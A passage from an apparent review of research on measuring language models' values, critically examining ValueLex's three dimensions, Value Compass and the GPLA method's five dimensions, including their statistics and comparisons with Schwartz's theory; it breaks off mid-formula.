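People can see two values as related and still feel a conflict between them when making a decision. For example, someone who thinks of doctors, who earn money by saving lives, may see wealth and helpfulness as related, but still feel torn between them when deciding whether to give money to a beggar.

### From knowledge of words to priorities

The dimensions in DeBERTa and the circle in the questionnaire embeddings are findings about language. They suggest that human writing contains much of the structure that psychologists find in ratings, and that models learn it. A model can represent power and universalism as opposites without favouring either.

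Research on personality suggests that language models' answers about themselves need not follow the structure in their knowledge of words. The review *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that factor models of people's questionnaire answers fit language models' answers poorly. By contrast, Geng and colleagues found a human-like structure inside Qwen, though the studies used different methods. *From Prompts to Constructs* also reports more success with scoring values in models' free text, which largely reproduced Schwartz's circle.

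Researchers need to measure what a model favours to learn its own priorities, and they need many respondents with different priorities to derive dimensions. It is not obvious what should count as a separate respondent when the same model can answer under hundreds of different settings and prompts.

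## What did the first study of models' own value words find?

In April 2024, Biedma and colleagues released ValueLex, the first attempt to derive a value system from words that language models list as their own values. Other researchers had been giving models questionnaires written for people, but Biedma and colleagues doubted that these suited a machine. In their example, a model is asked whether sanctity matters to it, and it answers that it has no inherent sacredness but that accuracy, objectivity and respect are important to it. So they let the models supply the values, and found three dimensions: competence, character and integrity.

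### From 15 questions to 197 words

The researchers gave each model 15 requests with much the same meaning, such as "Give me words that describe your set of values". In eight of them, they addressed the model as an LLM (large language model) or a language model, and in another three they asked which values lie behind its responses. This wording probably affected the answers. A nurse asked which values she holds as a nurse would probably mention patience and leave out music or her children, and a chatbot asked about its values as a language model is similarly likely to describe its job.

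The study used 32 models, including versions of GPT-4, Gemini, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. Of these, 23 were aligned, two were only instruction-tuned and seven were only pretrained. To get more respondents, the researchers ran each model under several sampling settings and counted each combination as a separate respondent, for a total of 525, or about 16 per model.

Sampling settings control how a program picks each word from the probabilities that the model calculates. One setting, the temperature *T*, raises each probability to the power of 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Another, called top-p, discards the least likely words and keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Suppose a model is about to name a value and has three candidates:

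| Next word | Original probability | Temperature of .5 | Top-p of .9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .60 | .78 | .67 |
| Fairness | .30 | .20 | .33 |
| Loyalty | .10 | .02 | 0 |

Both settings change how often less likely words appear, but neither can make loyalty more likely than accuracy. In a longer answer, an unusual first word can lead to a different list, so the settings do create some variety, though the probabilities still come from the same model.

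Biedma and colleagues used matching rules and GPT-4 to pick the value words out of the answers. They collected 43,884 words, about 84 per respondent, which they reduced to 197 different terms. The number of terms depends heavily on the filtering. Ye and colleagues, who later reused ValueLex's data, counted 745 unique values from its fine-tuned models (those with training beyond pretraining). The 197 terms also include closely related words such as "empathy" and "empathetic", which the judges in the Spanish study would probably have merged.

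### From 197 words to three dimensions

The researchers next ran a factor analysis of which words tended to appear together, choosing the number of dimensions from the eigenvalues. They then computed an embedding for each word and grouped the words by meaning using k-means. This method starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each word to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its words, and repeats those two steps until the groups stop changing. Finally, they had GPT-4 name the groups, which was meant to keep their own biases out of the names.

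| Dimension | Subdimension | Example words |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Self-competent | Accuracy, improvement, completeness, knowledge |
| | User-oriented | Helpful, factual, cooperativeness, informative |
| Character | Social | Friendliness, empathetic |
| | Idealistic | Altruism, patriotism, environmentalism, freedom |
| Integrity | Professional | Confidentiality, explainability, accessibility |
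| | Ethical | Unbiased, justice |

The k-means step doesn't use information about which respondent gave which word, so the final groups partly reflect similarity of meaning and can't be read as shared priorities. Biedma and colleagues report no loadings and, unlike the Spanish team, did not repeat the analysis on separate halves of the data, so it is hard to judge how stable the three dimensions are.

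They compare the dimensions with Schwartz's values. Competence has elements of achievement and power, character has elements of benevolence and universalism, and integrity partly resembles conformity, tradition and security. The main difference they see is that the models' dimensions do not inherently conflict. They argue that competence and character do not conflict in models the way the pursuit of achievement can conflict with benevolence in people, perhaps because models have no personal motives or social life.

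The method could hardly have found a conflict between values, though. A model asked for its values lists only qualities it treats as good, and it can include both accuracy and kindness without having to choose between them. People asked for their good qualities would do the same.

### What the pretrained models listed

Biedma and colleagues also applied the procedure to the pretrained models alone, which accounted for 183 respondents. Their responses contained 11,652 words and 564 different terms, and yielded four dimensions that resembled Schwartz's four higher-order groups.

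The aligned and pretrained models also listed quite different words. The aligned models listed words like "accuracy", "inclusivity", "unbiased" and "user-friendly", while the pretrained ones listed "religion", "marriage", "money", "leisure", "power" and "art". When asked for its values, a pretrained LLaMA model listed family, cherish, happiness, work, money, health, faith, religion and friends. The five values that Pan and Huang's Chinese respondents named most often all have a counterpart in this list. The aligned Baichuan model listed respect, accuracy, fairness, kindness and efficiency.

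The researchers conclude that pretrained models absorb human values from their training text and that later training shifts those values towards what people expect of an AI system. If that is right, a framework made for people might suit a pretrained model fairly well but miss many of a chatbot's values.

But a pretrained model may just be continuing a text. On the web, a phrase like "List your values" often comes before a list that some person wrote, so a model that predicts text well should produce a similar list. When Biedma and colleagues asked a pretrained LLaMA 2 to complete a sentence beginning with "I", it continued with someone's question about whether to upgrade a computer's memory. The model's mention of marriage is no better evidence that it values marriage than this question is that it owns a computer. If so, the four dimensions describe the people who wrote the training text,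 and their resemblance to Schwartz's groups is unsurprising. GPT-4 may have added to the resemblance, since it named the groups and its training text very probably included Schwartz's theory.

A similar doubt applies to the aligned models, which may have learned from examples how an assistant is supposed to describe itself. The contrast between the two lists is good evidence that later training changes what models write about their values, but much weaker evidence about what guides their choices.

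The size of the contrast is also uncertain. The paper's appendix attributes the 197 terms to aligned models, but a figure presents the three-dimensional system as coming from all the models. If Ye and colleagues' count of 745 is closer to the number of different values the fine-tuned models listed, those models' vocabulary was not obviously narrower than the pretrained models'. The study included four matched pairs, the base and chat versions of two sizes each of Baichuan and LLaMA 2. Comparing the lists within each pair would have shown more clearly what later training changed, but the published word lists combine the models.

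In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues trained four pretrained Llama and Qwen models on example answers and repeatedly asked them questions during training on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. When a small Llama model learned from real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by .38, mostly in the first tenth of the training. When the same model learned from a set of synthetic task instructions, the probability of a neutral answer barely changed and that of a supporting answer rose by .15. Further training on preferred and rejected answers usually changed the models' answers less, because the two kinds of answer in standard datasets express much the same values.

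In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained pretrained models on survey answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied each group's share of the data from 0 to 100%. On questions covered in training, models that answered directly favoured the majority group even more than the training data did. This preference carried over, more weakly, to questions not covered in training.

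Both experiments support Biedma and colleagues' view that later training has a large effect on the values models express. They also suggest that the effect depends on which training examples are used, so there is no reason to expect every developer's training to produce competence, character and integrity. But the experiments measured opinions on particular topics, which are narrower than values.

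### The sentence-completion test

To measure how strongly each model held the new values, the researchers adapted a psychological test that Julian Rotter published in 1950. Test-takers are given the first few words of a sentence and finish it, on the theory that an ambiguous beginning draws out concerns they might not report if asked directly. Biedma and colleagues turned Rotter's 40 beginnings into 50, including "My greatest fear", "Other LLMs" and "I secretly". One model completed "My greatest worry is" by saying that its training data might not be representative enough.

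GPT-4 scored each completion for each value from 0 (conflicts with it) through 3 (neutral) to 6 (agrees with it). The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them over the 50 beginnings, the sampling settings and repeated runs. They also scored a small set of completions by hand and compared the results using quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

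*O* is the proportion of completions that the human scored *i* and GPT-4 scored *j*, and *E* is the proportion expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Because the differences are squared, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The kappa was .8, so the squared disagreement was a fifth of the amount expected by chance.

This good agreement shows that GPT-4 read the completions much as a person would, but not that the completions reveal what a model values. For example, Tulu 2, an instruction-tuned model, completed "I" with a sentence about liking to spend its free time reading books and learning new things. A judge could reasonably count this as valuing knowledge, but a language model has no free time, so the sentence looks like an imitation of a person.

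The models generally scored highest on competence, especially its self-competent subdimension. Mistral and Tulu models emphasised competence more than other models did, while Baichuan leaned towards integrity and GPT-4 scored low on character. Pretrained models had neutral scores, instruction-tuned models scored slightly higher on every subdimension, and aligned models scored higher still.

The pretrained models may have had consistent tendencies despite their neutral scores. A question about computer memory has nothing to do with empathy or justice, so it would presumably get a 3 on both. The test also measured only the dimensions in the table above, so a model could have kept returning to family and faith with little effect on its scores.

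The researchers chose the beginnings partly because they could bring out all of these dimensions, and some, such as "Being transparent", "Feeling empathy" and "Misinformation", come close to prompting for a particular value. An aligned model will usually say something favourable about transparency and empathy, which raises its scores without showing how it would rank those values.

Larger models scored higher on competence and slightly lower on the other dimensions. Biedma and colleagues suggest that this reflects a trade-off between priorities, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the dimensions do not conflict. The pattern may have other causes, since the size of 11 of the 32 models was unknown and models of different sizes often came from different developers. A larger model may also write more informed completions, which a judge could mistake for a greater emphasis on competence.

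Finally, the researchers scored GPT-4, Mistral Large and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 chat model on Schwartz's values and on moral foundations theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They found that hedonism, tradition, loyalty and sanctity had little relevance to the models, and took this as support for giving models their own value system. But Schwartz's system can describe a person who cares little for pleasure by giving hedonism a low score, and it could describe a model the same way. A better argument for a new system is that the old one leaves out a value that models have, and "explainability" may be one.

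### Ye and colleagues' criticisms

Ye and colleagues criticised ValueLex when they presented their own method, GPLA, in 2025. They argued that direct questions invite flattering answers. People tend to report socially acceptable values and may be unaware of others until a situation makes them relevant, and research on language models has also found self-reports unreliable. This is a serious problem for ValueLex, because developers train chatbots to give answers that people approve of, and almost every word in its three dimensions describes a quality that a company would be happy to advertise.

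Biedma and colleagues also found three of Schwartz's values missing from the collected words: achievement, self-direction and hedonism. They counted a value as missing if no word's embedding was similar enough to the value's own. The result depends on the similarity cutoff, since they saw achievement in their competence dimension and had "freedom" on their list.

Ye and colleagues recovered all three values by asking models for advice. For example, they counted advice to consider "lifestyle enjoyment in the new city" as hedonism. But a model that gives such advice may be respecting the user's priorities and need not value pleasure itself. Indirect questions avoid some flattery, but they make it less clear whose values the answer reflects.

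Their objection to the respondents is harder to answer. They point out that changing the sampling settings does little to steer a model towards different values, as the example with accuracy and loyalty would suggest. Treating 16 settings of one model as 16 respondents is like having one person fill in a form 16 times. If the model tends to list confidentiality next to explainability, the analysis will count that habit many times. Even the 32 models are not fully independent, since three are versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Liu and colleagues also found that a model trained on another model's outputs can pick up that model's preferences, even when the outputs contain no opinion questions.

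Ye and colleagues judge models by a human structure in their last criticism, that the words' tendency to appear together contradicts Schwartz's circle. They want a new value system because Schwartz's may not fit models, so they can't also assume that a correct method would reproduce his circle. The complaint about missing values has the same weakness, because a complete list of a model's values might not include hedonism.

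The test also matched words to the three values that the researchers had judged to be missing, so the results for those three depend on words that fit them poorly. Achievement is one of the three, and it is also one of the two self-enhancement values that matched the circle. A fairer test would apply the same procedure to lists written by people, whose survey answers are known to form the circle. If those lists didn't form the circle either, the method would be at fault.

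### Value Compass

Despite these problems, researchers soon used the three dimensions to compare models. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) presents an online platform that scores 33 models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on four systems: Schwartz's ten values, the five moral foundations, a safety taxonomy and the ValueLex system (listed as "LLMs' Unique Value System"). Three of the ValueLex researchers worked on the platform. It uses the original ValueLex dimensions and subdimensions, without deriving them again from the newer models.

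Yao and colleagues changed how values are measured because, they argue, questionnaires and multiple-choice tests measure what a model knows about values and not whether it acts on them. In their comparison, LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had implausibly high scores on moral questionnaires and much lower ones when they had to respond to realistic scenarios. Their platform therefore generates scenarios, lets each model respond freely, and uses other models to identify the values in the responses. The same argument counts against ValueLex, which got the words for its dimensions by asking models directly.

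The platform also selects scenarios that bring out differences between models, and updates them as new models appear. This makes the scores more useful for choosing a model, but the differences may be larger than in ordinary use. Value Compass lists a strong preference for user-oriented values as its first finding for the ValueLex system. In the 2024 sentence-completion test, models had emphasized self-competence most.

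## How does the 2025 method derive five dimensions from models' text?

Ye and colleagues designed GPLA to avoid the problems they saw in ValueLex. They ask models for advice instead of asking them to list values. A judge model, a language model that scores other models' text, then scores the advice for every value word. The researchers can correlate these scores as they would people's ratings. To make the respondents differ, they use anchoring prompts, which tell a model to answer as an assistant holding a stated value. The method produced five dimensions: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

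### From four collections of text to 123 words

The researchers first compiled a value lexicon from text that models had already written. They used ValueBench, a set of answers to requests for advice; BeaverTails, an AI safety research dataset; the words from ValueLex; and statements from an earlier study of their scoring method, Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV).

| Source | Material | Value labels | Different values |
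|---|---|---|---|
| ValueBench | 11,928 answers | 37,526 | 330 |
| GPV | 24,179 short statements | 62,762 | 361 |
| BeaverTails | 10,008 short statements from 3,012 answers | 21,968 | 395 |
| ValueLex | Words listed by models | 5,151 | 745 |

Together the four sources contain 1,183 different values. Ye and colleagues criticize ValueLex's direct questions, but it supplied the widest vocabulary. Some of that variety may come from different forms of the same word.

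To illustrate the method, suppose a user asks a model whether to leave a secure job for a start-up. The model replies that the user should look at the company's finances first, but that a new challenge would help them grow.

A parser (GPT-3.5 Turbo with special instructions) breaks such text into "perceptions", short statements that each express something the author values. It might extract "One should check a company's finances before joining it" and "New challenges help a person grow". The term comes from a 1948 theory that people's values affect what they notice. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie et al., 2025) gives the example of a planned park. Someone who values pleasure thinks of the recreation it will offer, and someone who values economic efficiency thinks of the cost.

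The longer preprint, *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024), reports that four master's and PhD students checked the parser. They judged 88 perceptions from human blogs, accepted about 90% as value-laden and true of the author, and estimated that the parser had found 94% of what it should have. These results may not hold for models' text, because bloggers mostly write about themselves and a model giving advice writes about the user.

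Kaleido, a smaller model, then identifies the values behind each perception. For *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties that people might consider in 31,000 situations, such as lying to protect a friend's feelings. They then trained Kaleido on the 218,000 results. The full system generates 100 candidates for a situation, then discards those it rates as irrelevant or too similar to others. In the start-up answer, it might link the statement about finances to prudence and financial stability, and the one about growing to challenge and personal growth.

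Sorensen and colleagues wanted Kaleido to output values on both sides of a question. For the lie, it outputs both honesty, which counts against lying, and the friend's well-being. A label therefore means that a value is relevant, whether or not the writer holds it.

Ye and colleagues support their choice of Kaleido with two figures that actually describe GPT-4's lists of values, on which Kaleido was trained. Three annotators unanimously approved 91% of the values in those lists, and people noticed missing values only 0.35% of the time. In a separate test by Sorensen and colleagues, people preferred the output of a mid-sized Kaleido to GPT-4's in about 56% of comparisons, so Kaleido is probably about as good. Its relevance ratings are less convincing, because they correlated at only .25 to .31, depending on the model's size, with the share of people who considered a value relevant.

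Finally, the researchers removed values that overlapped in wording or meaning, keeping the more frequent one each time. In their diagram of the method, "well-being" occurs 14,701 times and "health" 826 times, so they removed "health". Health was the second most common answer when Pan and Huang asked Chinese people what mattered most to them. This filtering cut the list from 1,183 values to 123, a 90% reduction. The Spanish team cut its list by only 13% when it removed synonyms.

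### How the judge model scores an answer

Each respondent was a model paired with a prompt. There were 33 models, from a Qwen 1.5 model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o, and 21 prompts, which gave 693 respondents. One prompt was the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant. The other 20 were anchoring prompts from an earlier study based largely on Schwartz's theory, such as "Answer questions as an AI assistant that desires being ambitious and successful".

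A language model wrote one question for each of the 123 words, in the voice of a user who wants advice about a dilemma. Its instructions included the example of choosing between a career one loves and one that pays well. Every respondent answered every question, giving 85,239 answers.

The parser broke the answers into perceptions, and the judge model, ValueLlama, compared each perception with each value. ValueLlama is a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. Ye, Xie and colleagues trained it on statements from psychological questionnaires and on the GPT-4 data behind Kaleido. It first estimates whether a perception is relevant to a value, then the probability that the perception supports or opposes the value. If *S* is the set of a respondent's perceptions that are relevant to value *v* and clearly for or against it, the respondent's score is

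$$w_v=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\bigl[p(\text{support}\mid v,s)-p(\text{oppose}\mid v,s)\bigr]$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. With invented probabilities, the start-up answer might give these results:

| Perception | Prudence | Challenge | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One should check a company's finances before joining it | .92 − .02 = .90 | Not relevant | .80 − .10 = .70 |
| New challenges help a person grow | Not relevant | .96 − .01 = .95 | .15 − .65 = −.50 |
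| Average | .90 | .95 | .10 |

The judge checks every answer for every value, so the other 122 answers also count toward the same averages. The respondent ends up with a row of 123 scores, as a student would after rating 123 words.

However, a student's rating measures how important a value is, while this score measures how favourably a respondent writes about the value when it comes up. A model that praises adventure once gets the same score as one that praises it equally warmly in every answer. The longer preprint reports an earlier application of the method to 17 models, in which spirituality scored between .85 and 1.00 and privacy between −.12 and .32. The models probably write favourably about spirituality whenever they mention it and weigh privacy against other concerns, so the gap is unlikely to mean that they care far more about spirituality.

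The judge may also find values too readily. When Ye and colleagues applied the lexicon to 512 real conversations with chatbots, the average conversation was relevant to 47.6 of the 123 values. They take this as evidence that the lexicon is comprehensive, but a typical conversation about something like a business plan seems unlikely to be meaningfully related to that many values. If one sentence counts towards many words, the scores for those words will tend to rise and fall together.

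### How accurate is the scoring?

Ye, Xie and colleagues tested ValueLlama on 200 questionnaire statements about 50 values that they had left out of its training. It judged relevance correctly in 90.0% of cases and support or opposition in 91.5%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 79.8% and 87.5%, and Kaleido 83.5% and 82.5%. This is a good result, but 146 of the statements supported their value, so a judge that always answered "support" would have scored 73% on the second task. Questionnaire statements are also written to express one value clearly, which makes them easier to judge than a model's advice.

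They also compared their scores for 791 human blogs with scores from Ponizovskiy and colleagues' dictionary of value words. If both methods measure the same values, their scores should correlate highly. For Schwartz's ten values, the correlations ranged from .00 to .14. Ye, Xie and colleagues blame the dictionary, which would count the word "money" as a sign of power even when the writer has just handed some lost money to the police. They may be right, but then the comparison does little to support their own method. Men's and women's blogs differed in the directions earlier research would predict, but by no more than .06 on the scale from −1 to 1.

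Another test, of stability, found that in 86.8% of 19,910 cases, a single perception pointed the same way, for or against a value, as the model's average for that value. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because a value that every model nearly always supports will look stable automatically. According to the longer preprint, all 17 models had averages on the same side for seven of Schwartz's ten values. On the three values that divided the models, agreement was 70% for power, 60% for hedonism and 58% for tradition, not far above the 50% or so that random scores would give.

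The GPV scores reproduced Schwartz's circle better than questionnaires did. When the 17 models filled in questionnaires, almost all the values correlated positively, whereas the GPV scores showed conflicts roughly where Schwartz expects them. Ye, Xie and colleagues suggest that ValueLlama has learned how values are related, and that this makes its scores coherent. If so, some of the structure in the scores may come from ValueLlama rather than from the models it scored.

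### The five dimensions

Ye and colleagues correlated the 123 words across the 693 respondents and ran a PCA. The scree plot flattened at the fifth or sixth component, and they kept five because these had high Cronbach's alphas. They also dropped 31 words to get clearer loadings and more consistent dimensions. The last column of this table is calculated from their figures.

| Dimension | Words | Highest loadings | Alpha | Average correlation between words |
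|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | 43 | Equity .89, empathy .89, teamwork .87 | .957 | .34 |
| Risk-taking | 24 | Challenge .81, boldness .80, adventure .80 | .919 | .32 |
| Rule-following | 15 | Realism .71, order .69, responsibility .68 | .842 | .26 |
| Self-competence | 6 | Confidence .60, impact .53, proactivity .46 | .761 | .35 |
| Rationality | 4 | Objectivity .71, evidence-based .65, logic .62 | .722 | .39 |

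Stability, conformity, safety, comfort and tradition load negatively on risk-taking. In the invented example, praise for a new challenge would raise the respondent's score on risk-taking, and praise for stability would lower it. Praise for prudence, which loads .68 on rule-following, would raise the score on that dimension. The PCA uses each score relative to those of the other 692 respondents, so a score of .95 for challenge is low if most of them approve of challenge even more warmly.

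#### What alpha hides

All five alphas exceed .7, the usual minimum, and social responsibility looks much the most consistent, but it also has the most words. If the words in a dimension have equal variances, the formula for alpha can be rearranged to give their average correlation:

$$\bar r=\frac{\alpha}{k-(k-1)\alpha}$$

The average correlation between words is .957 / (43 − 42 × .957) = .34 for social responsibility and .722 / (4 − 3 × .722) = .39 for rationality. Rationality therefore has the most closely related words, despite having the lowest alpha. Four typical words from social responsibility would have an alpha of about .67, which is below the minimum, and 43 words as closely related as those in rationality would have an alpha of about .97.

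This also affects how many dimensions are kept. Rule-following easily meets the threshold with an average correlation of .26 because it has 15 words. Four words that were just as closely related would have an alpha of .59. Choosing between five and six dimensions by their alphas thus favours long lists, and a small sixth dimension could be rejected even if its words were more closely related than those in rule-following. The alphas are also somewhat inflated because the researchers had already removed words, partly to improve them.

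#### The breadth of social responsibility

Nearly half of the 92 remaining words belong to the social responsibility dimension. They include democracy, justice and environmental sustainability, but also hope, personal growth and work-life balance. Equity shares 79% of its variance with the dimension, while cultural preservation, at the bottom of the list, shares 20%.

This dimension also includes words that describe a good assistant, such as user-centred (.72), accuracy (.49) and professionalism (.48). ValueLex spread accuracy, empathy and justice over its three dimensions, whereas GPLA puts them all in one, so the two studies differ on the distinctions that ValueLex was based on. Being a good assistant and caring about society may go together in models because developers train for both. The names of the dimensions are only a rough guide to their contents. For example, "unbiased" belongs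 to social responsibility, while "neutrality" belongs to rationality and "responsibility" to rule-following.

Social responsibility may also be partly a general endorsement dimension, like the first component in the Spanish ratings. Ye and colleagues do not report centring their scores. In the longer preprint, they argue that GPV already standardises the data because one outside judge rates everyone. This removes differences in how respondents use a rating scale, but some respondents may still write approvingly about more things than others. For instance, a model told to desire power over others might show less support for equity, honesty, hope and professionalism. Those four words would then correlate even if they had little else in common.

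### How the dimensions relate to each other

| | Social responsibility | Risk-taking | Rule-following | Self-competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | −.10 | | | |
| Rule-following | .31 | −.55 | | |
| Self-competence | .16 | .28 | .09 | |
| Rationality | .40 | −.15 | .29 | .02 |

The components of an ordinary PCA are uncorrelated, so these figures presumably come from scores the researchers later calculated from each dimension's words. The only strong conflict is between risk-taking and rule-following.

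Ye and colleagues fitted a circular model like Schwartz's to these correlations. They report that social responsibility is near rule-following on the circle and risk-taking is opposite it. The model's estimated correlation between exactly opposite dimensions is −.58, close to the −.55 between risk-taking and rule-following. They conclude that the value system has a circular structure.

However, five dimensions are not much evidence for a circle. The correlations would fit a line almost as well, with rule-following at one end, then rationality and social responsibility, then self-competence, and risk-taking at the other end. Schwartz's second conflict is between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. The nearest equivalent here would be between self-competence and social responsibility, but these correlate slightly positively.

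The researchers also checked whether the results depend on the questions. They scored 17 models under the default prompt twice, once from answers to GPV's questions and once from answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. On average, a model's two sets of scores correlated at .87, though the correlation was only .19 for an early Mistral model. Ye and colleagues see this as evidence that the five-dimensional structure is robust. But they only compared each model's scores and did not repeat the PCA with the second set of answers. If most models score high on social responsibility and low on risk-taking, even the scores of two different models will correlate highly.

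### How the dimensions relate to Schwartz's values

The researchers had the judge score the same respondents on Schwartz's ten values and correlated the results with the five dimensions.

| | Social responsibility | Risk-taking | Rule-following | Self-competence | Rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | .05 | .60 | −.36 | .16 | .08 |
| Stimulation | .04 | .58 | −.20 | .31 | −.10 |
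| Hedonism | −.30 | .49 | −.32 | .05 | −.27 |
| Achievement | .01 | .24 | .20 | .66 | .06 |
| Power | −.35 | .16 | −.20 | .10 | −.10 |
| Security | .32 | −.78 | .62 | −.06 | .21 |
| Conformity | −.12 | −.72 | .42 | −.13 | .17 |
| Tradition | .19 | −.57 | .36 | −.06 | −.11 |
| Benevolence | .65 | .09 | .09 | .11 | .12 |
| Universalism | .41 | .18 | −.15 | .11 | .47 |

Risk-taking is very similar to Schwartz's axis of openness to change versus conservation. It correlates positively with all three openness values and negatively with all three conservation values. Risk-taking and security share about 60% of their variance, although Ye and colleagues call the correlations between the two systems "only weak to moderate". Social responsibility is closest to benevolence, and self-competence to achievement.

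Some of this similarity arises because the two systems share words. Stimulation, conformity and tradition are among the 24 words that make up risk-taking, and achievement is one of the six in self-competence. The same judge scored these words for both systems, so the correlations partly compare a word with itself.

Rationality has the weakest links with Schwartz's values, with no correlation above .47. This means only that a respondent's support for objectivity and logic is hard to predict from its scores on Schwartz's ten values. Ye and colleagues interpret it as a difference between models and people, and add that models are often more rational, but the correlations don't show that people lack such a value. Renner found a dimension of intellectualism in Austrian German, and the Spanish equilibrium dimension included "reason" and "good sense", so rationality may be a value that people also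 hold but Schwartz's list leaves out.

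## Does a model-derived system fit language models better than Schwartz's values?

Ye and colleagues compared GPLA's five dimensions with Schwartz's values on three benchmarks and a coverage check. The five dimensions came first on nearly every measure, and the researchers concluded that their system captures models' values better. But most margins were small, and parts of the study's design favoured the new system. Other researchers have applied Schwartz's values to models directly, with mixed success.

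### Do the words group as each system predicts?

PCA derives groups of words from the ratings. In confirmatory factor analysis (CFA), the analyst assigns words to dimensions beforehand, then checks how well these assignments reproduce the correlations between words. Each word usually loads on only one dimension, so "equity" and "adventure" can correlate only as much as their dimensions, social responsibility and risk-taking, do.

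The gap between the predicted and observed correlations gives a number called chi-squared (χ²). If the arrangement is right, χ² should be about equal to the degrees of freedom (*df*), which is how many variances and correlations there are to reproduce, minus how many quantities the analyst estimates. Any excess is misfit. The RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) spreads the excess over the degrees of freedom and the *n* respondents. The CFI (comparative fit index) compares the excess for the proposed model *M* with that for a baseline *B* in which no two words correlate. When both models have some excess, the formulas are

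$$\text{RMSEA}=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2_M-df_M}{df_M\,(n-1)}}\qquad\qquad \text{CFI}=1-\frac{\chi^2_M-df_M}{\chi^2_B-df_B}$$

A model that fits perfectly has an RMSEA of 0 and a CFI of 1. Researchers usually want a CFI of at least .90 and an RMSEA of no more than .08, or preferably .95 and .06, and generally consider an RMSEA above .10 poor. The table also gives the AIC and BIC, which penalise a model for each quantity it estimates. Lower values of both are better.

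| System | CFI | RMSEA | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPLA's five dimensions | .68 | .12 | 265 | 1,145 |
| Schwartz's four groups | .56 | .10 | 340 | 1,484 |
| Schwartz's ten values | .23 | .11 | 324 | 1,464 |

None of the three fits acceptably. The CFI puts GPLA first and the RMSEA puts it last.

CFI and RMSEA disagree because the two systems have different baselines. Dividing the RMSEA by √(1 − CFI) gives roughly the RMSEA of the baseline, which is .21 for GPLA and .15 for Schwartz's four groups. The words in the GPLA analysis were evidently more strongly correlated, so its five dimensions leave more correlation unexplained even though they explain a larger share of it.

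If both analyses had used the same words, the baselines should have been about the same. The AIC and BIC also suggest that the words differed. The BIC exceeds the AIC by *k*(ln *n* − 2), where *n* is the number of respondents and *k* is the number of quantities estimated. With 693 respondents, *k* is about 252 for the four groups and 194 for GPLA. A standard model with *w* words and *f* correlated dimensions has 2*w* + *f*(*f* − 1)/2 quantities, which is exactly 252 for 123 words in four groups and 194 for 92 words in five dimensions. (The figures for the ten values imply about 103 words.) So Ye and colleagues apparently fitted Schwartz's groups to the whole lexicon, but fitted GPLA's dimensions only to the words they had kept because those words grouped clearly. If so, the AIC and BIC can't show which system fits better, since they are comparable only for models of the same data.

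Schwartz's values were also at a disadvantage because only the five dimensions were fitted to the scores. Ye and colleagues derived those dimensions from half of the scores and tested them on the other half. This guards against fitting noise, but the same models and prompts could appear in both halves, so the test involved new combinations of them rather than new models. For Schwartz's system, an embedding model assigned each word to the value closest in meaning. In the four-group version, every word apparently had to be put in a group, even words with no obvious group, such as "punctuality" and "logic". Embeddings are also poor at telling opposites apart, as Pellert and colleagues found with questionnaire statements, so "change" could end up in the same group as "stability".

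Allowing each word only one dimension is awkward for Schwartz's theory too, because he arranges values in a circle where each overlaps with its neighbours. A word on the border between universalism and self-direction should load on two of his four groups. To test the theory itself, the researchers would have to check whether neighbouring values correlate more strongly than distant ones.

### Predicting which model is safer

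A value system is more useful if it predicts something besides values. Ye and colleagues took prompts and safety scores from SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, and had their judge model score the values in each model's responses to the prompts. They then trained a simple classifier to predict which of two models had the higher safety score. The classifier calculates a total *s* for each model, which is a weighted sum of its value scores, and converts two totals into a probability:

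$$P(i \text{ is safer than } j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}$$

For example, the weight for social responsibility was .81. If one model scored .5 higher than another on this dimension and the same on all the others, its total would be .40 higher, and the classifier would give it a 60% chance of being the safer model.

The classifier was right 87% of the time (± 9) with the five dimensions, 81% (± 15) with Schwartz's four groups, and 74% (± 16) with his ten values. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The ranges overlap considerably, so the order could easily change with another set of models.

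The ten values did worse than the four groups that summarise them, which is odd because the ten should contain at least as much information. The classifier probably fitted some of its weights to chance, since it had more of them to estimate from few examples. Ye and colleagues list safety scores for only 17 models. Ten of these score above 90 out of 100, and two are .01 apart, so some pairs are practically tied. Having so few models favours a short list of values over a long one, so the comparison between five dimensions and four groups, which differ by six percentage points, is more informative.

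The word "prediction" also overstates what this test shows, because the value scores came from responses to the benchmark's own prompts. A model that gives instructions for a crime will score low on rule-following and low on safety for much the same reason. The result would be more impressive if values measured in career advice predicted how a model responds to a request for malware.

Ye and colleagues also report that models whose value scores agreed more between ordinary and harmful prompts tended to be safer, with a correlation of .73. But this depends on the three least safe models. Among the other 14, the published figures give a correlation of about zero.

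### Training a model towards a set of values

In the third benchmark, Ye and colleagues used each value system to train a model. They adapted BaseAlign, a method that other researchers had developed for Schwartz's values. It needs a target score for each value, and Ye and colleagues obtained these from about 16,000 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one answer to the other. The target *x* is the number that makes the total of

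$$|x-\text{score of preferred answer}|-|x-\text{score of rejected answer}|$$

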